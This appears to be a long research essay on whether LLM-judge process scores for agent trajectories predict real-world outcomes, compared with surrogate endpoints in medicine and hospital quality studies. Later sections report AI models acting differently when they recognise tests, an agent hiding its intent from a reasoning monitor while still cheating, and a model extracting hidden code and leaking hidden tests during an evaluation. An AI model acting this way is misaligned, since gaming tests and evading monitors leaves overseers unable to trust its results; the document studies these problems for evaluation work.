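Mohammadi gave a judge with 14 billion parameters only the customer's request and the final reply. Four of the six types of fault leave the reply unchanged, so this judge could not have detected them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type, and it flagged their clean originals just as often. A smaller judge with 8 billion parameters flagged 397 of 400 runs, so it had a recall of 0.99 but could not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones.

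When the 14-billion-parameter model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults of those four types and none of 100 clean runs. It was much weaker on faults in the reply itself. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to the reply in each of 50 runs. The model caught an invented voucher all 8 times but caught the other three promises only once in 42 runs.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used the same method on agents that work with electronic health records. She planted 416 faults in copies of 193 verified runs, including orders for the wrong patient, doses ten times too high or too low, and skipped laboratory checks. Six open-weight judges (models whose parameters anyone can download) then rated the faulty and clean runs. The table gives the judges' average results when they were told to check each step.

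| What the judge saw | Δ, final answer unchanged | Δ, final answer changed | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The responses from the record system made a large difference, since without them a judge cannot tell whether a reported laboratory value is the real one. The agent's reasoning made judges worse at this task, lowering Δ for misreported values by 0.18. Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge's explanation admitted that the value contradicted the record, but the judge did not count the error as a reason to flag the run.

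The study also shows that a correct outcome can hide a skipped step. The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 runs in which Ghafouri had removed a required laboratory check, because the final order was still correct. Such cases were much rarer in unmodified runs, where a stricter rule-based checker flagged 9 of the 587 that the grader had accepted (1.5%). In all 9, the agent was right to place no order but had not looked up the result that justified this.

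When faults are rare, most of a judge's warnings can be false. If one run in a hundred contained a fault, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct, because even a low rate of false alarms on the other 99 runs would produce more warnings than the one faulty run. If five runs in a hundred contained a fault, 63% of its warnings would be correct.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Mohammadi let a real model run the support desk for 60 cases, and 13 went wrong because the agent stopped too early. A judge that checked each step flagged 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of 50 early stops that Mohammadi had planted. *BabelJudge* (2026) degrades correct trajectories in nine ways and asks judges to pick the better version. It is also unclear whether these changes resemble the mistakes agents make.

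These tests show whether a judge can recognise a skipped check, but not how often skipping one leads to harm. Ghafouri assigned levels of potential harm by fixed rules, without clinician review. To learn whether a process score predicts harm or benefit, evaluators have to observe actual outcomes.

### What clinical trials found about substitutes

Medical researchers face a similar choice between waiting for a late outcome and using a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, gives blood pressure as an example of one that works. Lowering it does not make a patient feel better, but many trials have shown that it reduces heart attacks and strokes, so researchers testing a new blood-pressure drug need only show that it lowers blood pressure. According to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised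 controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, between 17% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their primary outcome, depending on the field and the definition.

The best-known failure of a surrogate concerns extra heartbeats after a heart attack. Doctors hoped that suppressing them would prevent sudden death, and the drugs encainide and flecainide did suppress them. The *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* admitted to its main comparison only patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress, so the surrogate had already responded to treatment. Yet in the final count reported by Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

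In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out a strict definition of a surrogate, under which testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate must be a valid way of testing whether it affects the real outcome. *Scoping and targeted reviews to support development of SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions* states the underlying condition more simply, as a requirement that the treatment's effect on the surrogate fully capture its effect on the final outcome. The heart drugs did not meet this condition, because they also affected survival in ways that the count of extra beats did not reflect.

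Few surrogates meet such a strict standard, and many researchers use a looser one. Of the 24 specialists asked to choose among definitions in *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in digestive oncology trials*, only 2 chose Prentice's, and 19 chose one that requires the surrogate to predict the effect of treatment. Even this looser definition requires more than a correlation between the surrogate and the outcome. In their 1996 review of surrogate failures, Thomas Fleming and David DeMets wrote that such a correlation is not enough to make a measure a surrogate.

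*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains how a measurement can predict individual patients' outcomes well but treatments' effects badly. Patients whose tumours shrink may live longer than other patients, but a drug that shrinks more tumours may not extend survival. The drug may have other effects, or an underlying difference between patients may influence both shrinkage and survival.

The same distinction applies to agents. Even if runs with higher process scores turn out better, a change that raises an agent's score may not improve its results. A developer who uses process scores to choose prompts or train models is relying on that improvement. An agent trained on a judge's scores could learn to report its checks more clearly without checking any better. To guard against this, Li, Liu and colleagues used independent tests to measure the results of their TQS training experiment.

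*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review, argues that doctors extended the trial's finding too far, from high-risk patients after a heart attack to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence. Similarly, a process score that predicts well for one kind of agent and task should not be assumed to predict well for others without direct evidence.

### Incremental value and the sealed endpoint

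Yan and colleagues brought the question of added value to agents. They define the incremental value of a process score as

Δ(S) = m(E | T, C, S) − m(E | T, C)

This Δ differs from Mohammadi's. Here S is the process score, and E is the later consequence it should help predict, such as whether a regression test proves useful. T is the terminal status, the paper's term for the visible outcome. C is the cost of the run, measured by the amount of text the model read and wrote, the time taken and the number of turns. The vertical bar means "predicted from", and m is the measure of prediction quality, which is AUC in the main analysis. The formula therefore compares the best prediction of E from everything available with the best prediction that leaves out the process score.

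S can correlate highly with E and still have a low Δ(S). For example, a judge might give good marks whenever the agent's test fails on the buggy code. Every useful test does this, so the marks will correlate with usefulness. But T already shows whether the test fails on the buggy code, so Δ(S) will be zero.

The consequence also has to be sealed, meaning that its value depends on material that neither the agent nor the judge has seen. If E came from the same execution as T, the comparison would show only that two readings of one measurement agree. If the agent could see the material, it could tailor its work to it. If the judge could see the consequence, it could report that as its score.

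For regression tests, the sealed material is the real bug fix. After one execution on the buggy code to establish the visible outcome, Yan and colleagues ran each submitted test three more times and built the endpoint in stages:

- E1: with the real fix in place, at least one test that had failed now passes, and none still fails.
- E2: a second run with the fix gives exactly the same result.
- E3: with an unrelated change in place of the fix, a test that had failed still fails.

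Of the 1,255 runs, 213 met E1. All 213 also met E2, and 208 met E3, the main endpoint. The extra requirements made little difference, and almost all the information came from the first run with the real fix. Other tasks have their own sealed material. A team could score a forecasting agent against next month's figures, or a bookkeeping agent against corrections that an accountant made later and kept separate.

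### What five judges added

The runs covered 158 tasks from seven Python projects. Three small Qwen3 models, with 4B, 8B and 14B parameters, acted as agents, and each run had a limit of 14 actions. Five judges read every trajectory. Four were Qwen3 models with 4B to 32B parameters, and the fifth was the 14B model again, but allowed to reason before scoring. Each judge rated grounding, reproduction, attribution, specificity and recovery from 1 to 5, and the process score is the unweighted average of these ratings.

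The researchers calculated the two terms of the formula using logistic regression, a standard method for turning several inputs into a probability. They fitted it on six projects, predicted the results for the seventh, and repeated this until each project had been left out once. A judge therefore got credit only for information that helped predict results on a project not used in the fitting. The intervals below come from repeating the whole procedure on resampled tasks.

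| Judge | AUC alone | Gain over visible outcome and cost | Gain once counters are included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.642 | +0.014 (−0.011 to +0.050) | +0.010 (−0.017 to +0.033) |
| 8B | 0.676 | +0.020 (−0.014 to +0.060) | +0.006 (−0.019 to +0.031) |
| 14B | 0.665 | +0.023 (−0.006 to +0.065) | +0.008 (−0.017 to +0.028) |
| 14B with reasoning | 0.700 | +0.018 (−0.012 to +0.057) | +0.010 (−0.012 to +0.031) |
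| 32B | 0.728 | +0.050 (+0.013 to +0.095) | +0.020 (−0.001 to +0.048) |

Visible outcome and cost alone reached an AUC of 0.826, and the 32B judge's score raised it to 0.876.

None of the four smaller judges made a difference distinguishable from zero, though small gains remain possible. When Yan and colleagues tested their method on artificial scores of known strength, it reliably detected a gain of 0.024, and the smaller judges' estimates all lie just below that. In direct comparisons on the same runs, the 32B judge's gain was 0.027 to 0.036 larger than each smaller judge's, and the intervals for all four differences excluded zero.

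Reasoning before scoring improved the 14B judge's standalone AUC from 0.665 to 0.700, but did not increase its gain over visible outcome and cost. The judge became better at recognising useful tests, but this improvement gave the evaluator no information beyond outcome and cost. An evaluator who looked only at standalone AUC would have added the reasoning step without benefiting from it.

The last column keeps the earlier information and adds eight behaviour counters, such as how many files the agent read, how often it searched, and whether it ever ran its own test. With these counters included, the 32B judge's gain falls to 0.020. Yan and colleagues conclude that counting recovers most of the information in the judge's scores.

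The study's own figures make it doubtful that the counters hold most of the judge's information. Adding them to visible outcome and cost raised the AUC only from 0.826 to 0.827, far short of the 0.876 reached with the judge's score and no counters. Using both the counters and the judge's score gave 0.847, lower than without the counters. The extra inputs probably led the regression to fit peculiarities of six projects that did not carry over to the seventh. The counters are easy enough to log anyway, but this result is weak evidence that they can replace a judge.

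The plain average of the judge's five ratings added more (0.050) than the overall mark out of 100 that the judge gave after them (0.030). Yan and colleagues chose the average after looking at a pilot of 312 runs, which could have inflated its measured gain. But the gain was larger in the 943 later runs (0.061) than in the pilot (0.031), although the later runs included all those by the weakest agent, for which the score added most.

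### Telling the judge the outcome

Many evaluation systems show the judge whether the run passed. To measure the effect, Yan and colleagues had the 32B judge score the same trajectories again with the visible outcome stated in words. The judge's standalone AUC rose from 0.728 to 0.831, a gain of 0.103 (interval 0.061 to 0.149).

Visible outcome and cost, without a judge, reached an AUC of 0.826. Adding the judge that knew the outcome raised this by 0.056, and adding the judge that did not raised it by 0.050, so showing the judge the outcome told the evaluator almost nothing more. Most of the apparent improvement from showing it the outcome was information that the evaluator had given the judge and got back as a process score. A published AUC for a process score is hard to interpret unless the publication states what the judge could see.

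Removing all tool outputs did not clearly change the 32B judge's performance: used alone, it had an AUC of 0.718, and the interval for the change (−0.070 to +0.050) allows for a moderate loss or a moderate gain. Ghafouri's judges, by contrast, depended heavily on the record system's responses. The likely reason is that the 32B judge could still compare the submitted regression test with the bug report, whereas a laboratory value in an agent's answer looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

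### Where the score was worth most

A test that does not fail on the buggy code cannot meet the endpoint, so the visible outcome alone ruled out 533 of the runs. In the other 722 runs, the test failed as it should, and the evaluator had only cost to tell the runs apart. In these runs, the 32B judge's score raised the AUC from 0.644 to 0.746 (interval for the gain 0.022 to 0.209). When the researchers split them at the median score, 42.0% of the tests in the upper half were useful, compared with 17.2% in the lower half.

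The gain from the process score also varied by agent. For runs by the 4B agent, visible outcome and cost alone had an AUC of 0.652, and adding the process score raised it by 0.110. For the 8B and 14B agents, the AUCs were already 0.862 and 0.836, and the score added 0.020 and 0.012. Neither of these two gains was distinguishable from zero. The overall gain of 0.050 therefore averages a large gain for the weakest agent with small, uncertain gains for the others, and a team with a capable agent should not expect a gain that large. The gain might be larger if the agent's visible outcomes are uninformative, as they often are in research or office work, but the study did not cover such tasks.

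Yan and colleagues repeated the analysis with other judges. Results for Google's Gemma 3 models followed the same pattern as those for Qwen3. The 27B version added 0.049, while the 4B and 12B versions added 0.002 and 0.003. A Qwen3 model with 30B parameters, of which only 3B are active at a time, added 0.010. In both families, the useful judges were the ones with the most active parameters. Larger models also differ from smaller ones in other ways, and none of these judges is close to leading models in capability, so the study can't show how much a leading model would add.

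Yan and colleagues also tested three published ways of scoring trajectories. The rubric from MCP-Bench, a benchmark for tool use, added 0.053. Agent-as-a-Judge, in which an agent examines another agent's work, added 0.034. TRACE, which combines efficiency, hallucination and adaptivity, added nothing (−0.006). The MCP-Bench rubric did as well as Yan and colleagues' own, which suggests that their score didn't work only because they built it for this endpoint. That was a concern because four of the five dimensions in their rubric relate to the endpoint's definition. The TRACE result shows that a list of process qualities can sound reasonable and still fail to predict a particular consequence.

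A more serious weakness is that 190 of the 208 useful tests (91%) came from two projects, sympy and xarray. Sphinx supplied 295 runs and only one useful test. A judge that gave sphinx runs low marks for any reason, such as unfamiliar code, would have ranked more than a quarter of the useless tests correctly without recognising anything about the agent's process.

The best way to check whether a score reflects the run itself is to compare runs of the same task. Yan and colleagues found 46 pairs of runs in which the same agent attempted the same task with the same visible outcome, but only one run's test was useful. The judge scored the useful one higher in 26 pairs, lower in 9, and the same in 11. This suggests that the score reflects something about the run itself, though 46 pairs are too few to say how much.

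The score's limited practical value fits this doubt. When the researchers rejected the half of runs predicted to be worst, they kept 97.1% of the useful tests with the process score and 93.3% without it, a difference of about eight tests. Scores based on only the first four actions also improved early predictions. But when the researchers used the score to pick the best of several attempts at the same task, the gain was only 0.006. Many groups of attempts contained no useful test to pick, which limited how much any score could help. Still, the score was more useful for identifying submissions that needed a second look than for choosing between attempts at the same task.

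## Do good scores in development predict good results in deployment?

Health researchers have compared process scores with later results for much longer than AI developers have. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005; first published in 1966) divides what an assessor can examine into structure, process and outcome. Structure is the setting of care, such as the equipment, the organisation and the training of the staff. Process is the care itself, including whether the doctor took a full history, ordered suitable tests and had good reasons for the treatment. Outcome is what happens to the patient. For an AI agent, the structure would be the model with its tools and permissions, and the trajectory is the record of the process.

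Donabedian called outcomes the "ultimate validators" of medical care, but he did not think assessors could rely on them alone. Medical outcomes, like deployment outcomes, can come late and have many causes besides the care itself. Whether a result is good can also depend on the patient's life. For example, doctors considered it good medicine to fix a dislocated hip in a certain position, but this could disable Navajo patients, who spent much of their time sitting on the floor or in the saddle.

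He described care as a chain in which each event is a means to the next, and argued that each link must be validated separately. For a coding agent, the chain might run from a careful process to a patch that passes its tests, then to a merge (when a maintainer accepts the patch into the project), a release, and software that people use. Most of the AI evidence concerns the later links. Hospital researchers have tested the whole chain, from process to outcome.

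### Heart-attack care in American hospitals

*Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction* (Bradley, Herrin and colleagues, 2006) compared process measures with death rates at 962 hospitals. It used seven process measures that American authorities already published for each hospital. Five concerned drugs such as aspirin and beta-blockers, one concerned advice to stop smoking, and one concerned the time taken to reopen the blocked artery. The death rate was the share of patients aged 66 or over who died within 30 days, adjusted for differences in risk between hospitals' patients.

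Several measures were related to mortality, but all seven together explained only 6.0% of the variation between hospitals, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. According to The Hospitalist's *Hospital Quality for AMI*, a summary of the study, no single measure explained more than 3.3%. Of the 180 hospitals in the best fifth for mortality, 31% were also in the best fifth for process scores, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

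In the same year, Peterson, Roe and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Association Between Hospital Process Performance and Outcomes*. They studied 64,775 patients at 350 hospitals and measured how often each hospital gave nine recommended treatments to eligible patients. In the quarter of hospitals with the lowest adherence, 6.31% of patients died in hospital, compared with 4.15% in the quarter with the highest. After adjustment for patients' condition, each 10% increase in a hospital's adherence was associated with 10% lower odds of death (95% interval 3% to 16%). But the correlation between adherence and mortality was only −0.30, so adherence accounted for about 9% of the variation in mortality. Bradley and colleagues had similar findings but emphasised how little the relation explained rather than the fact that it existed.

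A process measure can be valid and still predict little, partly because the share of variation it explains depends on how much hospitals differ. Suppose that every 10 points of adherence lower a hospital's death rate by half a point. If adherence has a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 10 points and death rates have one of 2 points, adherence explains

(0.5 / 2)² = 0.0625

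or about 6% of the variation in death rates. Now suppose the weaker hospitals improve, so that the standard deviation of adherence falls to 5 points while everything else stays the same. Adherence then explains less than 2%, although the treatments help each patient as much as before. In the same way, if every agent under comparison runs its tests, a score for running tests can't separate good agents from bad ones, even if an agent that stopped doing so would fail more often.

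Chance also hides real effects. The median hospital in the Peterson study contributed 139 patients. At a death rate of 5%, about seven of them would die, and chance alone would typically move the hospital's rate by 1.8 points in either direction, nearly as much as the 2.2-point difference between the top and bottom quarters of hospitals. Some measures also don't match the outcome they're compared with. Drugs prescribed at discharge mostly protect patients over the following years, so 30-day mortality captures little of their benefit.

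Peterson and colleagues found that two of the treatments most strongly related to deaths in hospital were drugs that doctors prescribe when patients go home. These prescriptions could not have prevented deaths in hospital, because only patients who survived received them. Hospitals that prescribed them reliably were probably better at other things too. A process score may likewise be only a sign that an agent is generally careful. The score could then help a team decide which runs to check, but raising it would not necessarily improve results, as with surrogate endpoints in drug trials.

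Other hospital studies are mixed. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates*, a review of 36 studies, found that researchers using the same approach had reached conflicting conclusions. Later work on national registers is more consistent. *Comparison of hospital variation in acute myocardial infarction care and outcome* found lower 30-day mortality at Swedish and UK hospitals that used recommended treatments more. In *Performance of hospitals according to the ESC ACCA quality indicators*, British patients who received most of the recommended care had 96% lower odds of dying within 30 days than those who received none. Treatment is unlikely to explain all of such a large difference, and some patients may have received little care because they were already dying.

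### Patches that pass their tests

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, studied whether software maintainers would accept agent-written patches that pass a benchmark's tests (*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 265 agent-written patches that had passed the tests and 31 that had failed. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an agent had written each patch.

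Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each agent's merge rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the agents' test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Even with this adjustment, METR estimated that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

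The reasons ranged from poor style to damage elsewhere in the code and bugs that the patch had not fixed. Agents with similar test scores also differed in code quality. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 60, 61 and 63 of the 95 issues, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Claude models on code quality. Patches that failed the tests were seldom valid. When maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues, they found a valid patch for only one issue.

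The gap is not a fixed limit on what agents can do, because each agent had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. The maintainers also made hypothetical decisions about old issues, without the automatic checks they normally use. METR found weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but this result depended on which models it included.

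METR tested a visible outcome rather than a process score, but the same data could be used to test a process score. A researcher with the trajectories could score all 265 runs and check whether the score predicts which passing patches the maintainers would merge. Yan and colleagues did a similar study with regression tests, using the real bug fix instead of a maintainer's decision.

### Research that runs but does not answer the question

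In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents work that no automatic test can grade. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the kind of data given to a model for tables has changed. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, as well as computing time for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

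The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. But the authors gave the papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the experiments poorly motivated, the conclusions unsupported and the writing hard to follow.

A process score for these runs could have been high or low, depending on the rubric. They might have scored well on checking and honest reporting, because the agents provided code to reproduce their results and dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. One agent also caught a statistical error in a result that seemed to reverse its main finding. The runs would have scored poorly on exploration. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after 5, and both agents gave up their most ambitious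 aims within ten hours, after small tests that could not settle the matter.

Kirgis and colleagues found these faults in the trajectories, which suggests that a good process score could have given early warning. But they read the logs to explain papers that had already failed, and a fatal decision is easier to recognise when you know how the project ended. To test the idea fairly, they would have to settle on a rubric and score the runs before the authors gave their verdicts.

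The agents also had AI reviewers. Over fifteen rounds, the reviewer built into the system never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But the study included no good papers, so these rejections don't show that the reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that it may reject everything, as some of the suspicious judges in the planted-fault experiments nearly did.

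Two papers are too few to support a general claim about research agents. The human reviewers were co-authors of the study and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. They also knew that an AI system had written the papers. A stricter or kinder reviewer might have given different marks, but would probably have reached the same verdict on papers with such basic faults. Both papers were over the conference's page limit. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

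### More code, few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI coding tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The tools ranged from automatic code completion to agents that work on their own. For developers who had adopted all of them, commits (recorded sets of changes to the code) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and releases rose by only 30%.

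The data also covered four large application marketplaces. The number of new applications rose in most of them, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any. The share of new applications that never found even a modest audience went up. The additional applications may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet, and we can't tell which from the data.

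A gap between commits and releases does not mean that the agents worked badly. Demirer and colleagues explain it by the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage at which the two count equally, this gives

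output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of AI-generated work and H is human effort, both starting at 1. If A triples and H stays the same, output rises by about 24%. However large A becomes, output can never rise by more than 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but they show how a large gain at one stage can nearly disappear at the next.

The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the matching may not have removed every difference between adopters and other developers. The study also covers little of the software that companies write for internal use. Given its results, commits and lines of code are still poor evidence of useful output, and the same caution applies to any behaviour counter that rises with how much work an agent does.

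METR compared a visible outcome with expert decisions, Kirgis and colleagues compared completed engineering with expert judgement, and Demirer and colleagues compared activity with output and use. These three AI studies show that a good intermediate result can be a poor guide to a later one, but none directly tested whether process scores predict deployment outcomes. The direct evidence on process scores comes from the hospital studies and, for agents, from Yan and colleagues' replay of regression tests.

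### Agents that recognise a test

A score can also mislead because the agent works differently during a test than in deployment. Donabedian raised this concern about doctors who know a colleague is watching them. Researchers had assured him that doctors soon get used to an observer and cannot change fixed habits, and that any change would make care look better than it was. He still considered the effect of observation an unsolved problem.

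In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation. The models took fewer covert actions when the researchers made them more aware of being tested, and took more when the researchers reduced that awareness. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising tests.

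A process score can be misleading if an agent is more careful when it recognises a test. Suppose an agent skips a required check in 2% of the runs it treats as tests and 20% of those it treats as real work. If it recognises half of its evaluation runs as tests, the evaluator will measure a skip rate of 11%. If a new version recognises 80% of them but is otherwise the same, the measured rate will fall to 5.6%, but users will see no improvement if both versions treat their requests as real work. Comparisons between generations of models are especially at risk, because newer models may be better at noticing signs of a test.

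Evaluators can try to hide the signs of a test, but Kirgis and colleagues consider this increasingly infeasible with capable models. They told their agents that reviewers would grade the papers against the conference's criteria, and the papers still failed. That makes sense if recognising a test mainly affects how an agent chooses to behave, because the agent can take more care but can't gain research judgement it lacks. Recognition is therefore a greater concern for scores of rule-following and honesty than for scores of skill, although an agent could also hide a skill by deliberately doing badly.

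Evaluators can search the agent's reasoning for mentions of being tested and compare runs with and without them. This misses runs where the agent is aware of the test but doesn't write that down. A better check is to apply the same process score to a sample of real work, with users' permission, and see whether the score falls.

### Training on the score

A score can predict well until developers start using it as a target. Suppose a judge gives credit when an agent writes that it has verified its answer. In 100 runs before training, the agent makes this claim in 50 and really did check in 40 of those (80%). It also checked in 5 of the 50 runs without the claim (10%), so the claim is informative. Developers then train the agent on the judge's score, and it learns to make the claim every time. If it still checks in only 45 of 100 runs, its score has risen even though it checks no more often,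 and the claim no longer helps the judge tell which runs include a check.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a coding agent that sometimes cheated by making tests pass without solving the task (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). A second model could often detect the cheating by reading the agent's written reasoning. When the researchers made the training reward depend on this monitor as well, the agent learned to leave its intentions out of the reasoning and continued to cheat. Rewarding reasoning that looked clean therefore made it less useful for detecting cheating.

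Something similar can happen within a single run, without any training. When AI reviewers criticised the basic design of the research, the agents Kirgis and colleagues studied narrowed their claims and added caveats, but didn't fix the weak experiments. Developers can also inflate a score by trying many prompts and keeping the one that scores best, since some of its advantage will come from features the judge happens to reward.

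Scores based on an agent's own statements are the easiest to satisfy in this way. Scores based on the environment's responses are harder to satisfy, because the agent has to run a check for the log to record one, but the agent can still run an empty check, such as a test that always passes. Training on process scores can still be useful, as the TQS experiment showed, but the score then needs to be validated again, because the earlier evidence came from agents that had not been trained on it.

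### Following scored runs into use

The most direct way to close the gap is to record the process score when a run ends, keep it unchanged, and track how the work performs in use. A team with a coding agent could store each patch's score, later note whether maintainers merged the patch, whether they had to revert it and whether users reported a fault, and then calculate the score's incremental value. Recording each stage separately would also show where the score stops predicting good results. If high-scoring patches get merged more often but cause as many faults as other patches, the score probably reflects reviewers' preferences rather than how well the patches work.

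The team also needs to track low-scoring runs, because if it uses only work that scores above 0.60, it won't learn how the rest would have turned out. It can let a random sample of low-scoring work through where mistakes would do little harm. If mistakes could do serious harm, experts who don't know the scores can instead review work from above and below the cutoff. METR's maintainers did a similar blind review, in which they didn't know who had written the patches.

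The number of runs needed to test whether a score predicts failure in deployment depends on how common failure is. If 10% of high-scoring runs and 20% of low-scoring runs fail, a team needs about 200 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, it needs about 23,500 in each. A team can therefore validate a score against common failures fairly quickly by following up on deployed runs, but for rare disasters it will have to combine many sources of data or rely on other evidence.

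Staged release can help show whether raising the score improves results, which following runs does not show. The developer gives a new version of the agent to a small, randomly chosen share of users, compares its results with those of the old version, and expands the release only if the new version's results are acceptable. Each release lets the developer compare one change in the process score with one change in results. After twenty or so releases, the developer could begin to see whether the versions that gained most in score also improved most in deployment results. Random assignment matters because cautious users may otherwise stay with the old version and make it look safer than it is.

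Delayed outcomes need a measurement date fixed in advance and the same follow-up for every run. Bradley and colleagues counted deaths within 30 days using insurance records, which included deaths at home. Peterson and colleagues counted only deaths in hospital and had to exclude 9,155 patients who moved elsewhere, because they could not follow them. A team that checks a patch only when someone complains has a similar problem, because it misses faults in code that nobody has used. Checking every patch after 90 days, and reporting how many could not be traced, would avoid most of this problem.

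The outcome should also be one that the agent can influence. Demirer and colleagues' results suggest that sales and user numbers are poor measures of a coding agent, because too much human work and too many other decisions come between a patch and a customer. The number of patches that maintainers have to reverse matters less to the business, but it depends more directly on the agent's work, so a process score has a much better chance of predicting it.

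## What goes wrong when test designers score the results?

A team that tracks how its scored runs turn out in use still has to decide which results count as failures, which runs to leave out and when to stop counting. The people who make these decisions often designed the test too. They can change the result without being dishonest, because many of the decisions have more than one defensible answer and the team usually knows which answer would help its agent.

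Suppose a team has built a test for office agents and wants to know whether the new version of its agent works more carefully than the old one. The team runs each version 200 times and scores the trajectories with its own rubric. It can influence the comparison before the first run, during scoring and when it decides what to publish.

### Tasks and rubric wording

Teams naturally build tests from tasks that have gone wrong, and this alone can produce an apparent improvement. Suppose the old version of an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, and the team keeps the 50 tasks the agent failed. The old version's recorded score on those tasks is zero, but it would pass about 25 of them if it were run again. Comparing a new version's results with the old records would therefore show a gain of about 50 percentage points even if the new version were no better. Running both versions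 on the tasks after they have been chosen removes this error.

The choice of tasks can also favour one agent over another. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models that each solve half of all tasks. If their failures are unrelated, then out of every 100 tasks, model A will solve about 25 that model B fails. On a test made of only those 25 tasks, A scores 100% and B scores zero.

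Milder versions of that test are common. According to Wohnig and colleagues, the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, kept only questions that five chosen models had all failed. The organisers wanted difficult questions, but the rule put those five models at a disadvantage against any later model. Wohnig and colleagues are promoting their own testing platform, so they have a stake in criticising existing tests, but the disadvantage follows arithmetically from the selection rule.

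Designers can also influence the score through the wording of the rubric. The top level for verification might require that the agent "checks its result", or that it "checks its result against a source it has not yet used". An agent that rereads the document it has just written meets only the first standard. Designers who have watched their own agent for months are likely to describe good checking in terms of what it already does. Both wordings are reasonable, and someone who sees only the final score can't tell how much it depended on the choice between them.

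### Excluded and ambiguous runs

After the runs, the team has to decide which ones count. Suppose 20 of the new version's 200 runs hit the time limit and 108 of the other 180 passed. The pass rate is 54% if the team counts the 20 runs as failures and 60% if it leaves them out. The team should leave them out if its server was slow, and count them if the agent started a command that never finished. When the team can't tell from the log which happened, people who expect their agent to do well will find the slow server more plausible.

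Other runs finish, but the rubric doesn't settle whether they pass. Suppose 30 of the 200 are ambiguous. A scorer who decides half of them in the agent's favour passes 15, while one who decides 70% in its favour passes 21. The six extra passes raise the score by 3 percentage points (6/200), even though the two scorers could agree on 97% of all runs. The comparison between the old and new versions doesn't change if the scorer is equally generous to both, but it becomes biased if the scorer knows which version is new and gives it more of the benefit of the doubt.

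A recent evaluation shows how large such effects can become. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer, and elsewhere it packed code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It therefore calculated the time horizon in three ways:

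| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Each way of scoring the runs that cheated has a drawback. Such a run has not solved the task, but the model might have solved it without cheating, so counting the run as a failure may understate the model's ability. Leaving these runs out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes rewards the cheating. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

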